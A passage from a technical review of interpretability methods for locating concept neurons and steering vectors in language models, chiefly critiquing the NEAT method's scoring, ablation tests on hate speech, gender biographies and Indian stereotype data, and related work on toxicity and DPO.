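The last layer has a different drawback. Its states go straight into the readout, so averaging them over every token roughly averages the model's next-word predictions. For hateful comments, many of those predictions will be "the", "and" or a comma.

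### Detection and steering in the 2026 studies

The vectors that Scherbakov and colleagues built also detected their concepts in human-written text. The researchers searched 128,000 chatbot conversations and as many web passages for the strongest matches to each vector, and had a language model check the results. Between 49% and 54% of the top matches contained a passage that clearly expressed the concept, and each of the 1,036 concepts had at least one confirmed example in each model. That coverage is impressive, but about half of even the top matches failed this check, and the test doesn't measure how many examples the vectors missed.

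In the steering tests, instruction-tuned models answered neutral prompts, and a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, staying on topic and being fluent. With the best layer and strength, the combined score averaged 1.18 to 1.27. Strong steering often damaged the text. At the highest strength, steering towards the opposite pole made 47% of Qwen's answers highly repetitive, compared with 1.9% of Gemma's.

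*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* studies prompts with one-word answers, such as "Paris is the capital of". In Gemma-2-2B, a linear classifier was over 93% accurate at every layer, but steering with the mean difference had no effect in early layers. It worked only in late layers, where reading out the model's answer at that layer began to give correct results. One vector changed London to Paris in the model's answers when applied at layer 22 of 26, but had no effect at layer 13.

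Wu and colleagues tested 24 concepts, including Paris, Einstein and freedom, in 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. To build a vector for each concept, they subtracted the mean of ten neutral sentences from the mean of three to eight sentences about the concept. They measured how much the vector raised the probability of words for the concept relative to words for a control concept, such as Tokyo when the concept was Paris.

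Larger Qwen3 models seemed easier to steer when the researchers used a common procedure that adds the raw vector at a fixed layer and strength. The trend disappeared when they scaled the vector to the length of the residual stream and chose the layer and strength on separate concepts. Steering still worked at every size, and in the five smaller Qwen3 models, 71% to 100% of the concepts passed all the controls. A weak result at one layer and strength is therefore poor evidence that a vector is bad.

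The three studies favour different layers:

| Study | What steering had to change | Best depth |
|---|---|---|
| Scherbakov and colleagues | Attitude or behaviour in a whole answer | 44–53% |
| *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Gemma-2-2B) | The next word | 85–92% |
| Wu and colleagues (Qwen3) | Probability of words for the concept | About 80% |

Different tasks probably explain much of this. A vector has to line up with the output matrix to change the next word, which seems to happen in late layers. A trait such as optimism affects many different words, so turning it into text may take several more layers. The searches also covered different ranges of layers. Scherbakov and colleagues tried only the middle third of each model, and the main search by Wu and colleagues stopped at 80% depth, although a separate test up to 90% also favoured late layers.

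### From a vector to neurons

A concept vector can be useful for classification, for steering or for finding the neurons that carry the concept. A vector that works for one use may not work for another. The classifier for Gemma-2-2B worked at layers where steering failed, and the best vectors for classification and steering usually differed. The 2026 studies include much less about finding neurons.

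A mean difference does contain some information about where it came from. Since layers only add to the residual stream, d is the sum of the differences in what each earlier part of the model wrote. Neuron k, with output weights v_k, contributes the share

(m̄_k⁺ − m̄_k⁻) · (v_k · d) / (d · d)

where m̄_k⁺ and m̄_k⁻ are its average activations on positive and negative texts. The shares of all the earlier neurons, the attention outputs and the embeddings add up to 1. A neuron whose output weights match d perfectly still contributes nothing if it is equally active on both kinds of text.

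Scherbakov and colleagues did a similar calculation for whole layers. In Qwen3-8B, feed-forward layers 9 to 18 made a net negative contribution along the final concept vector, and layer 19 was the first to make a positive one. Neurons in a middle layer may therefore respond strongly to a concept while weakening its direction.

These shares show which neurons produced the vector, but not which later neurons respond to it or whether removing any of them would change the output. Wu and colleagues directly compared steering with a single neuron and steering with a vector. When they fixed the activation of the neuron most selective for a concept, the text got worse and the concept did not appear, whereas the vector for the whole concept did steer the model. The neurons also looked less selective on new examples. In one model, the gap between their activations with and without the concept fell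 from about six standard deviations to about two.

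## Scoring every neuron with one concept vector

NEAT uses a concept vector to score each neuron's direct effect on the words for that concept. Kavuri and colleagues feed the concept vector into GPT-2 large as if it were a token, remove one neuron at a time, and measure how the probabilities of a list of target words change.

### The NEAT procedure

1. Build the concept vector c, the plain mean of the final-layer states over texts that contain the concept.
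2. Choose target words for the concept, such as a list of hate-related terms.
3. Feed c into the model in place of a token embedding, as a text that is one token long, and keep the residual stream at every layer.
4. At each layer, compute the stream after the feed-forward layer twice, once as normal and once with one neuron's output weights set to zero.
5. Apply the readout to both versions immediately, without running the later layers.
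6. Add up the absolute changes in log-probability over the target words, and rank all neurons by this sum.

Let r be the stream before the feed-forward layer adds its output F, and let m_k v_k be the contribution of neuron k to F. The two versions of the stream are

o = r + F

o_(−k) = r + F − m_k v_k

and the neuron's score is

E_k = Σ | log p(t | o_(−k)) − log p(t | o) |

where the sum runs over the target words t. For example, if removing a neuron lowers the log-probabilities of two target words by 0.5 and 0.2 and raises that of a third by 0.1, its score is 0.8. Neurons from all layers compete in one ranking. For hate speech, Kavuri and colleagues kept the top ten.

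The published formulas for step 4 show neither attention nor the normalisation that GPT-2 applies before each feed-forward layer. Attention matters less than usual here because a one-token text has only one position to attend to. The normalisation matters more because without it, a neuron's dot product grows with the length of the vector, so a long concept vector could produce activations far outside the normal range.

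For gender, Kavuri and colleagues use their separate vectors for male- and female-stereotyped biographies, along with two word lists, one with words like "he", "father" and "king" and one with words like "she", "mother" and "queen". To find male-stereotypical neurons, they feed in the male vector and compute

E_k(male) = Σ_male |Δ log p(t)| − Σ_female |Δ log p(t)|

where Δ log p(t) is the change in a word's log-probability when the neuron is removed. For female-stereotypical neurons, they feed in the female vector and swap the two sums. A neuron that affects both lists equally scores zero, so this version at least has a control, which the hate version lacks.

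### Differences from scoring one prediction

Like the log-probability score of Yu and Ananiadou, NEAT compares two early readouts and ignores what later layers do with the neuron's output. The two methods differ in other respects:

| | Score for one prediction | NEAT |
|---|---|---|
| Input | One sentence | One vector averaged over many texts |
| Target | One word | A list of words |
| Operation | Add the neuron to the stream before its layer | Remove the neuron from the stream after its layer |
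| Sign of the effect | Kept | Discarded |

Adding a neuron and removing it give different scores whenever other neurons in the layer affect the same words. In the earlier example of two identical neurons in one layer, adding either one alone raises the first word's log-probability by 1.81. Removing either one from the full layer lowers it by only 1.19, because the other neuron already makes the word fairly likely. The neurons' combined effect is 3.00, but the two removal scores sum to 2.38 and the two addition scores sum to 3.62.

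Removing a neuron is closer to an ablation, since both leave the rest of the layer in place. It also shares ablation's problem with redundancy, so if several neurons in a layer promote the same slur, they could all rank low.

Kavuri and colleagues also use the earlier score as a baseline, but their description of it differs from the original. They describe ablating the neuron instead of adding it, and measuring the change for the word to which the model assigns the highest probability instead of the correct word. If the experiments followed this description, they did not test NEAT against the published score.

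### Using an output state as an input

The concept vector comes from the end of the model, but NEAT inserts it at the beginning. The vector entering the first layer normally represents the token the model has just read, while the state leaving the last layer mostly determines which token comes next.

In GPT-2 the swap makes some sense, because the model uses the same matrix for its input embeddings and its output scores. The row for "coffee" is both the word's embedding and the vector that the model compares with the final state to get the word's logit. A final state that strongly predicts "coffee" should therefore point partly towards that word's embedding, and feeding it back in is a little like feeding in a blend of the embeddings of the likely next words. This argument does not apply to Llama-7B, which has separate input and output matrices.

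Even in GPT-2 the match is imperfect. The final normalisation, between the last layer and the output matrix, rescales each coordinate. A final state also tends to be much longer than an embedding, because 36 layers have added to it. Each layer normalises its input, so the layers' additions would stay near their usual size and might be small next to c. Every layer would then receive nearly the same vector, close to c.

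Kavuri and colleagues make this simplification explicitly in a side experiment that groups neurons by activation. They write the activation of every neuron, in any layer, as

m_k = σ(u_k · c)

This treats c as the input to every layer, as if the layers below had changed nothing. If the stream stays close to c, it is already in a form that the output matrix can decode, so readouts from the lower layers may be more meaningful than they are for an ordinary token.

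NEAT's one-token input also removes all context. In Yu and Ananiadou's experiments, value neurons often depended on attention for information from earlier words. A neuron that promotes insults after "you are such a" may therefore stay inactive when the model receives only c, and an inactive neuron scores zero however strongly its output weights promote insults.

Averaging the texts' states before running the neurons can also hide a neuron's response, because σ is not linear. Suppose a ReLU neuron has dot products of 4, −2 and −2 with the states from three hateful comments. Its activations are 4, 0 and 0, which average 1.33. But the average dot product is 0, so the neuron is inactive on the averaged state. Averaging first could therefore miss a neuron that responds to one kind of hate, such as threats.

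These objections show that c is an unusual input, but NEAT may still pick the right neurons. A simple check would be to compare each neuron's activation on c with its average activation on the original comments. If the two were unrelated, the scores would describe little beyond how the model handles an artificial vector.

### How an irrelevant neuron can win

NEAT's score has another weakness, wherever the vector comes from. Log-probabilities depend on the logits of the whole vocabulary, so a neuron can change them for all the target words without changing any of those words' logits.

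This invented example, which does not come from Kavuri and colleagues, uses a vocabulary of four words, of which the first two are target words. Neuron A adds 1 to the logit of each target word. Neuron B adds 3 to the logit of the third word, which is unrelated to the concept. The rest of the stream adds nothing to any logit, and the normalisation has no effect.

| Neurons present | Logits | Log-probability of each target word |
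|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1, 1, 3, 0 | −2.28 |
| B only | 0, 0, 3, 0 | −3.14 |
| A only | 1, 1, 0, 0 | −1.01 |

Removing A lowers each target word's log-probability by 0.86, for a score of 1.72. Removing B raises each one by 1.27, for a score of 2.54. NEAT would rank B first, although B promotes only an irrelevant word.

B scores higher for two reasons. The absolute value removes the sign, so the score doesn't show that removing B makes the target words more likely. The sum also counts the same shift once for every target word. With a list of twenty words, the shift from a neuron like B would be counted twenty times, whereas a neuron that promotes only one or two slurs would get most of its score from those words.

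This could matter in practice if c mostly leads the model to predict common words. A neuron that strongly promotes "the" would then take probability away from every hate-related term. The same neuron would score highly for a list of cooking terms, so repeating the calculation with neutral words would identify it.

Keeping the sign of each change would help with B, whose score would become −2.54 while A's stayed at 1.72. But a neuron that subtracts 3 from an irrelevant word's logit makes the target words more likely without promoting them, and it could still score 2.54. Subtracting the average change for a set of neutral words would deal with both cases, since a shift that is the same for the target and neutral words cancels out.

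The gender version uses a subtraction of this kind. Suppose the first word is "he", the second is "she", and A adds 1 to the logit of "he" only. B is unchanged. Removing A changes the log-probability of "he" by 0.93 and that of "she" by 0.07, so A's male score is 0.93 − 0.07 = 0.86. Removing B changes both by 1.47, so its score is 0.

However, the gender formula takes absolute values before subtracting, which creates new problems. The table adds two more invented neurons, C and D, each in a layer with B but without A. The last column keeps the signs and shows how much each neuron widens the gap between the log-probabilities of "he" and "she".

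| Neuron | Added to the four logits | Male score in NEAT | Score with signs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| B | 0, 0, 3, 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| C | 1, −1, 0, 0 | −0.09 | 2.00 |
| D | −1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.94 | −1.00 |

Neuron C makes "he" more likely and "she" less likely, so it separates the two words more than any other neuron here. Its NEAT score is still close to zero because the two effects are nearly the same size. Neuron D gets the highest male score even though it makes "he" less likely.

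If the signs are kept, the term for the whole vocabulary cancels exactly, and the score is the neuron's effect on one logit minus its effect on the other. This would be a better measure for finding neurons that push the model towards male words. The absolute version may still suit someone who wants neurons that affect male words in either direction, but it would miss neurons like C.

The word lists also need to be the same length, or the formula needs to use averages instead of sums. With twelve male words and ten female ones, a neuron that shifts all of them by 1.5 would get a male score of 3.0 even though it doesn't distinguish between the genders.

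### Counting passes and readouts

Kavuri and colleagues describe NEAT as probing all neurons in a single pass. They also state that it reduces the number of forward passes from O(n·m) to O(n), where n is the number of neurons and m the number of examples. O(n·m) means that doubling either n or m doubles the number of passes.

Both descriptions omit some of the computation. Building c takes one forward pass per example, so the number of passes still grows with m. Feeding in c takes one final pass, on a single token, after which the method needs a readout for every neuron. The table compares the main options for 2,000 texts and the 184,320 feed-forward neurons of GPT-2 large.

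| Method | Runs of the model | Readouts for scoring neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing each neuron on each text | 369 million | 369 million |
| Scoring one prediction per text | 2,000 | 369 million |
| NEAT | 2,001 | 184,320 |

The O(n·m) figure is accurate for ablation but not for Yu and Ananiadou's score, which needs only one run per text. NEAT needs fewer readouts than that score but no fewer runs.

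Most of the arithmetic is in the readouts. Each readout multiplies a vector of 1,280 numbers by a matrix with 50,257 rows, which takes about 64 million multiplications. Scoring every neuron therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^13 multiplications for one vector and about 2.4 × 10^16 on 2,000 sentences.

The overall saving is smaller than this 2,000-fold difference because building c also takes computation. If the comments average 80 tokens, the 2,000 runs take about 1.1 × 10^14 multiplications, roughly ten times as many as scoring the neurons with c. Both methods need these runs, and with them included, NEAT takes about 1/190 of the arithmetic needed to score the sentences one by one.

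Most of that remaining gap is avoidable too. A neuron's output weights don't change between sentences, so one can multiply them by the output matrix once and store the results, which would fill about 19 gigabytes at two bytes per number. For each new sentence, one would then rescale the stored scores by the neuron's activation, add them to the existing logits, and adjust for the normalisation. Scoring 2,000 sentences this way would take roughly 4 × 10^13 multiplications, plus the exponentials for the softmax. This is only a few times the computation needed to score one vector in the ordinary way, and it would show how each neuron's effect varies between comments.

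### Comparing weights with a concept direction

A much cheaper method needs no readouts for the ranking. It takes a concept direction d and measures how closely each neuron's output weights point the same way:

cos(v_k, d) = (v_k · d) / (‖v_k‖ ‖d‖)

Scoring every neuron in GPT-2 large this way takes about 240 million multiplications, fewer than four readouts take. Finding d takes additional computation, as it does for NEAT.

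In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used this method to study toxicity in GPT-2 medium. They averaged the model's final-layer states over each comment and trained a linear classifier on these averages, using a dataset of 561,808 comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. The classifier was 94% accurate on held-out comments. They then ranked the model's 98,304 neurons by the cosine between their output weights and the classifier's direction, and kept the top 128.

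Many of these neurons promote recognisable kinds of toxic language. One in layer 12 promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and one in layer 16 promotes "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward". To test the effect on generated text, Lee and colleagues subtracted a scaled copy of one neuron's output weights from the final-layer state. On prompts that tend to produce toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.305. Subtracting the classifier's direction instead lowered it to 0.245.

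This experiment is evidence that the neuron's output weights point in a toxic direction. It is weaker evidence that the neuron normally causes toxic text, because the researchers subtracted the vector whether or not the neuron was active. The cosine also ignores activation, so a neuron gets the same score whether its activation on hateful text is 0, 0.1 or 4. It ignores the length of the output weights too, which affects how much the neuron adds to the residual stream.

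Activations can be negative, which reverses what a neuron writes. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) shows how much this can matter. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely than the rejected one. Lee and colleagues had attributed its effect on toxicity to lower activations in the toxic neurons. Yang and colleagues tested this in four models. In the original model, they set the activations of the 256 neurons with the highest cosines to their average values after DPO. If those neurons explained DPO's effect, this should have reduced toxicity about as much as DPO did.

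| Model | Share of DPO's reduction from the 256 neurons |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 23.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 16.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.5% |

Most of the reduction came from other neurons. Yang and colleagues measured each neuron's activation times the projection of its output weights onto the toxic direction, (m_k v_k · d) / ‖d‖, before and after DPO. A neuron whose output weights point away from toxicity still adds to the toxic direction if its activation is negative, but ranking neurons from highest to lowest cosine similarity with that direction puts such neurons at the bottom.

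In GPT-2 medium, toxicity fell from 0.545 to 0.407 when the researchers changed all the toxic-aligned neurons that had positive activations and contributed less to toxicity after DPO. It fell to 0.216, close to DPO's 0.210, when they also changed neurons that pointed the opposite way and had negative activations. In Llama, adding this second group lowered toxicity only slightly, from 0.488 to 0.465, and only a broader set of neurons came near DPO's result.

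The test concerns what DPO changed, so the 256 neurons could still be important for toxicity in the original model. But the result is a good reason to include the activation and its sign when ranking neurons. If two neurons have output weight vectors of equal length, one with a cosine of −0.2 and an activation of −3 writes more in the concept's direction than one with a cosine of 0.5 and an activation of 0.1.

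A highly aligned neuron may also fail to respond to text about the concept. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) trained classifiers for race and ethnicity in Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They ranked neurons in the last four layers by cosine and kept those of the top 20 whose promoted words clearly matched the group. They then measured these neurons' average activations on text about each group.

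The match was only partial. The neurons for Latino cues had average activations of 0.83 in Llama and 0.71 in Qwen on text about Latino people, the clearest results in the study. The neurons for Asian and Native American cues were less consistent, and some had small or negative averages on text about their own group. Some neurons also promoted a narrower set of words than their label implies. For example, one of the neurons for Asian cues in Llama promotes Chinese surnames such as "Huang" and "Wang". Hu and colleagues acknowledge that selecting neurons by cosine similarity can miss those that contribute through non-linear interactions with other neurons.

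To find neurons that respond to a concept, it makes more sense to compare the direction with input weights. *Model Surgery* (2024) does this with classifiers for behaviours such as toxicity. A gated neuron has two input vectors, one of which is called the gate vector. In a model with 352,256 feed-forward neurons, *Model Surgery* selects 16,384 gate vectors whose cosines with the classifier's direction are clearly higher than those of random vectors.

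A comparison with random vectors has to account for the number of neurons scored. In the 1,280 dimensions of GPT-2 large, the cosine between two random vectors typically differs from zero by only about 0.03. But the highest cosine among 184,320 random vectors, one for each neuron, would be about 0.12, so a cosine of 0.12 at the top of a ranking would be no evidence of a concept neuron. Real weights are not random, and directions that many neurons share could raise this baseline.

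In *The Psychology of an AI Hacker*, Mayoral-Vilches, Osuna and Cornago (2026) take directions for 171 emotion concepts from stories that a 4-billion-parameter cybersecurity model wrote. They compute the dot products of the "calm" direction, taken after layer 21, with the gate vectors in the model's later layers. They use random directions as a control and flag a neuron if its dot product is more than three standard deviations from what those directions give.

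About half a percent of neurons passed. The number flagged in each later layer was between 1.0 and 2.7 times the number for a random direction, so in some layers the "calm" vector flagged no more neurons than chance. Even at twice the chance rate, half of the flagged neurons could be false positives. The pattern of dot products for "calm" also had a correlation of 0.92 with the pattern for "serene" and 0.86 with that for "patient", so the neurons were not specific to calm. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues treat the flagged neurons only as candidates for later tests, which seems right.

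The choice between input and output weights can also affect what happens when researchers edit a model. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, try to erase concepts such as Harry Potter from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They first find groups of neurons that are active together on text about the concept, and use the weights of each group to compute one direction that it reads and another that it writes. They then subtract these directions from the neurons' weights. For output weights and a direction f of length 1, the edit is

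v_k ← v_k − δ (v_k · f) f

where δ sets the strength. Editing the input weights alone tended to erase more than editing the output weights alone, perhaps because it stopped the neurons from responding to the concept in the first place. Suslik and colleagues edit both, since the output weights would otherwise still contain the concept.

They also found that some of a model's knowledge about a concept lies outside the feed-forward neurons. When they removed concept-related directions from a small set of token embeddings and left every neuron unchanged, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the concept fell to 49.4% in Gemma and 45.8% in Llama, compared with 25% for guessing. Replacing the same embeddings with an average embedding left accuracy at 62.8% and 69.6%, so the loss did not come only from disturbing those tokens. Ranking neurons, with NEAT or by comparing weights, cannot locate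 this knowledge.

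## What happened when the selected neurons were switched off

NEAT's scores come from an artificial input and an early readout, so they need checking on real text. Kavuri and colleagues checked them by zeroing the output weights of the top-ranked neurons in GPT-2 large and rerunning the whole model on hateful comments, biographies and sentences about Indian stereotypes. The effects were large each time, but removing certain small sets of neurons can break a language model, and a broken model also stops predicting slurs and preferring stereotypes.

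### Hate speech

The comments come from a collection that Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon built to study personal attacks on Wikipedia (*Ex Machina*, 2016). Personal attacks are a different category from hate speech, since "you are an idiot" attacks a person but not a group.

Kavuri and colleagues made the concept vector from 2,000 of these comments, zeroed NEAT's top ten neurons and measured how well the model predicted the last token of ten comments. The ten came from the same 2,000. Each comment contributes only a two-thousandth of the vector, so the overlap probably matters little, but Kavuri and colleagues call them the "top 10" without explaining the ranking. For comparison, they also removed ten neurons chosen by other scores, each computed from a single comment:

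| Score used to pick ten neurons | Average probability of the true last token | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| NEAT | 0.0005% | −12.2 |
| Change in log-probability on one comment | 10.0% | −10.9 |
| Size of activation | 0.7% | −5.2 |
| Size of activation × length of output weights | 39.6% | −1.1 |
| Log-probability from the neuron's contribution alone | 85.3% | −0.2 |
| Gain in probability | 85.3% | −0.2 |
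| Length of output weights | 98.7% | −0.01 |

An eighth score, activation divided by the word's rank, gave the same averages as the size of activation. This is expected because Kavuri and colleagues define rank as the word's position in the model's prediction, which is the same for every neuron.

The results don't include the model's scores before ablation. The last row suggests that GPT-2 gave these tokens a probability close to 1 before ablation, which is unusual for this model. The comments may repeat one phrase many times, or their last token may be the second half of a word. In either case, predicting the last token would have little to do with hate.

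General damage to the model could explain NEAT's result. Without the ten neurons, the average log-probability was −12.2, which is worse than the −10.8 from guessing uniformly among the 50,257 tokens. If a broken model gave three quarters of its probability to a few unrelated tokens and spread the rest evenly, every other token would also have a log-probability of −12.2.

Removing only the concept of hate should leave the model's English intact, so it should still rank a grammatical ending far above most of the vocabulary. Instead, the correct token's rank fell to between about 10,600 and 19,000 on all ten comments. Kavuri and colleagues take the similarity of the ten results as evidence that the neurons generalise, but a broken model would also do about equally badly on every comment. Testing ordinary comments could have distinguished between the two explanations, but the experiment included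 none.

NEAT's lead over the single-comment score is also smaller than it looks. With that baseline, the correct token had an average probability of 10.0% and an average reciprocal rank (one divided by the rank) of 0.102. The simplest explanation for both numbers is that one test in ten was almost unaffected and the correct token became extremely unlikely in the rest. Those other tests would then have an average log-probability of about −12.1, practically the same as with NEAT.

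Kavuri and colleagues argue that neurons chosen on one comment fail on others, but their examples for this baseline mostly contradict that. Switching off ten neurons chosen on comment 0 lowered the log-probability to −14.5 on that comment and to −14.4 on comment 2. Switching off NEAT's neurons lowered it less, to −11.6 and −12.4. Switching off neurons chosen on comment 2 lowered the log-probability on comment 0 to −8.8, which is still a probability of only about 1 in 6,500.

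The highlighted failure comes from another baseline, which chooses neurons by the log-probability from each neuron's contribution alone. Switching off those neurons left the correct token in first place even on the comment used to choose them, so the result is not evidence about transfer. The easy transfer in the first baseline may be a sign that switching off its neurons damages the model in general.

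Earlier results for the same model support this. When Yu and Ananiadou zeroed the ten best neurons for a sentence in GPT-2 large, the probability of the correct word only halved, and zeroing the ten most active neurons raised it slightly. In the hate experiment, zeroing ten neurons apparently lowered the probability by a factor of more than 100,000, and zeroing the most active neurons lowered it far more than zeroing those with the largest gain in probability. The two experiments used different texts, but this hardly seems enough to explain why the ranking of the methods reversed.

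### Gender in biographies

The gender experiment gave more specific results. Kavuri and colleagues prompted the model with a biography and separately added up the next-token probabilities of a list of masculine words and a list of feminine words. They counted the prediction as male if the masculine total was higher, and as female otherwise. The table shows how often the prediction matched the person's labelled gender.

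| Neurons zeroed | Accuracy on men's biographies | Accuracy on women's biographies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 95.1% |
| 1 male | 69.2% | 98.6% |
| 3 male | 11.9% | 99.1% |
| 11 male | 5.0% | 99.2% |
| 1 female | 97.6% | 13.9% |
| 3 female | 96.2% | 4.3% |
| 11 female | 96.5% | 2.9% |

The sample supposedly had 400 biographies, but some of the reported accuracies differ by only 0.02 percentage points. With 400 biographies, any two different accuracies would be at least 0.25 points apart, so the figures must come from a larger sample or from an average over several samples.

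General damage is a less likely explanation here, because switching off each set of neurons changed the predictions in the expected direction and accuracy for the other gender stayed high. A badly damaged model might choose one gender for every biography, but choosing the expected one both times would be a coincidence. Still, the measure depends only on which total is larger, so it would not show whether the probabilities of all gendered words had fallen sharply.

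A neuron could produce these results by representing the person's gender or by promoting words like "he" regardless of gender. Suppose that masculine words are 15 times as likely as feminine ones after a man's biography, and that feminine words are 15 times as likely as masculine ones after a woman's. Suppose also that one neuron multiplies the ratio of masculine to feminine words by 20 after every biography. Switching it off lowers that ratio from 15 to 0.75 for the man and from 0.067 to 0.0033 for the woman. The test now counts both as female, so accuracy is 0% for men and 100% for women. But the ratio is still 225 times higher for the man, so the model has lost none of its information about gender.

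After the 11 male neurons were removed, the model predicted "female" for 95% of the men and 99% of the women, which resembles this example. Comparing the ratios directly, for instance with the separation score used for activations, would show how much information about gender remained.

The biographies also make the task easy, because they contain first names and pronouns. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) introduced them to study bias in predicting people's occupations. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) explains that the gender labels come from the pronouns, because the people had not reported their gender. The test therefore mostly measures whether the model continues with the pronoun that the biography already uses.

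Kavuri and colleagues seem to recognise this in their appendix, which describes the neurons as responsible for "associating gender with gendered pronouns present in the dataset" and not merely for storing bias. This description is more cautious than "male-stereotypical neurons". A stereotype is an assumption about someone whose gender the text doesn't state, such as a nurse or a surgeon. De-Arteaga and colleagues also made versions of the biographies without explicit gender indicators, which would have tested stereotypes better.

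### Stereotypes and knowledge of gender

Veloso and Schütze (2026) directly tested the difference between stereotypes and knowledge in *GKnow*. Their prompts include "The nurse identifies as", where "female" would be a stereotype, and "The sister identifies as", where it is correct. They used integrated gradients to find neurons that contributed to the stereotyped answers in Llama-3.1-8B and zeroed the top 10 or 50. The table shows how the model divided its probability between the expected gender, the opposite gender and a neutral word such as "person" or "they".

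| Prompt and answer | No neurons zeroed | 10 zeroed | 50 zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype, expected gender | 67.7% | 63.6% | 47.0% |
| Stereotype, opposite gender | 28.9% | 26.4% | 23.8% |
| Stereotype, neutral word | 3.4% | 10.0% | 29.2% |
| Factual, expected gender | 91.5% | 90.1% | 79.9% |
| Factual, opposite gender | 7.2% | 7.9% | 12.4% |
| Factual, neutral word | 1.3% | 2.0% | 7.8% |

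Removing 50 neurons made the stereotyped answer 20.6 points less likely and the factually correct one 11.6 points less likely. The neurons are thus somewhat specific to stereotypes, but removing them also made the model less likely to identify a sister as female. A benchmark with only prompts about stereotypes would count this as a success. Veloso and Schütze conclude that ablation is an unreliable way to remove gender bias, and they list NEAT among the methods that rely on it.

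They also found a neuron in OLMo-7B that mattered for predicting pronouns from names, from words like "sister" and from stereotyped occupations. When its activation is positive, it promotes "spokesman" and "handsome" and suppresses "she", "her" and "woman". A neuron like this could produce NEAT's gender results without distinguishing stereotypes from facts.

### Indian stereotypes

For the third experiment, Kavuri and colleagues used sentence pairs from *IndiBias* (Sahoo, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024), a dataset for measuring stereotypes in an Indian context. The sentences in a pair are nearly identical, but one fits a stereotype better. For example, a football game excites "him" in one sentence and "her" in the other. The sentence with the higher log-probability counts as the model's preference, and a model is considered unbiased if it prefers the stereotypical sentence in 50% of pairs.

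GPT-2 large preferred the stereotype in 344 of 561 pairs, or 61.3%. Removing one male neuron lowered this to 55.4%, and removing 11 lowered it to 50.3%. Removing 11 female neurons lowered it to 50.1%, and removing one male and one female neuron lowered it to 50.6%. With 561 pairs, the standard error is about two points, so the last three results are practically the same.

A model that chose at random would also score 50%, so this result could come from either less bias or less ability to tell the sentences apart. *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing* reports that removing 50 neurons from Llama-7B improved its score on StereoSet, a benchmark for stereotypes, from 58.5 to 70.4, the best score of any method in the comparison. The same edit cut accuracy from 51.9% to 2.0% on arithmetic and from 63.5% to 28.5% on reading comprehension. Bias scores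 can therefore be misleading, even when they are supposed to penalise models that prefer nonsensical sentences, as the StereoSet score is.

Another problem is that most of the Indian dataset is not about gender. Only about 247 of its 800 English pairs concern gender, and the rest cover religion, caste, age, disability, physical appearance and socioeconomic status. The 561 pairs in the experiment must therefore include many that are unrelated to gender.

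Removing 11 male neurons reduced the number of stereotyped choices by 62. If all of that change came from the gender pairs, the model's preference for gender stereotypes would have fallen to about 36%, a clear bias in the opposite direction. This assumes that the sample included all 247 gender pairs and that the model initially preferred the stereotype in 61.3% of them. If some of the change came from other pairs, removing "male" neurons also changed the model's choices about subjects such as caste or age. Neither possibility fits the conclusion that the edit neutralised a gender stereotype. Separate results for each topic would show which one is right.

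### Removing clusters of neurons

Kavuri and colleagues also tested whether neurons for a concept form groups. They grouped the neurons by their activations for the concept vector using k-means, which sorts items into groups with similar values. They then zeroed all the neurons in the group with the highest average NEAT score.

| Clustering setting | Accuracy on men's biographies | Accuracy on women's biographies |
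|---|---|---|
| No neurons zeroed | 98.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 (top cluster) | 87.9% | 52.3% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 40.8% |
| 33 | 42.7% | 40.5% |
| 50 | 35.8% | 19.3% |
| 100 | 16.8% | 9.7% |

Each neuron has only one activation here, so k-means can only divide a line of numbers into intervals. It groups two neurons together if their activations are similar, even if one promotes "he" and the other promotes "Tuesday", so it cannot show whether neurons with related meanings belong together.

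The meaning of the numbers in the first column is also unclear. They are the number of clusters in the description of the method, but the number of neurons removed in the discussion of the results. With 100 clusters, the average cluster in GPT-2 large would have about 1,800 neurons.

The average accuracy of 13% in the last row is strange, because the scoring rule assigns every biography one of two genders, and a model that always chose the same gender would average 50%. Either removing the cluster reversed the model's predictions or the researchers used a stricter rule, perhaps one that required a gendered word to be the most likely next token. Under a stricter rule, the steady decline in accuracy would look like general damage to the model. The small difference between men and women at a setting of 33, a setting Kavuri and colleagues describe as more balanced but less accurate, would then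 have little to do with fairness.

### A few neurons can disable a whole model

General damage from ten neurons may sound implausible, but several studies have found similarly small sets with this effect in other models.

*Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing* describes two such neurons, both in layer 2 of Llama-7B. In a search for gender bias, they ranked highly for the prompts "The nurse is a" and "The guard is a". However, they respond to the special token at the start of the text, which comes before any mention of a nurse or a guard. Zeroing both neurons cut accuracy from 51.9% to 7.5% on arithmetic and from 63.5% to 31.5% on reading comprehension.

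Switching off the selected neurons also disrupts later layers. On "3+5=", the model's answer changed from 8 to 1, and the activation of a layer-19 neuron that promotes "eight" fell from 3.79 to 0.48. For comparison, zeroing a neuron found through the nurse prompt changed the activations of two earlier arithmetic neurons by only 0.8% on average.

The two general neurons remained in the top ten even when the researchers averaged importance scores over 1,000 prompts about gender. NEAT may be especially likely to select such neurons because it scores everything on a one-token text, whose only position is the first.

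Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, deliberately looked for neurons on which everything depends. They gave each model four prompts, covering general knowledge, mathematics, programming and a second language, and kept units that were among the most active on all four. By "neuron" they mean one row or column of any of the model's projection matrices, including those in attention. Removing 90 of these units from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, or 0.007% of the total, brought accuracy on all four kinds of task to zero. Their controls rule out several simple explanations:

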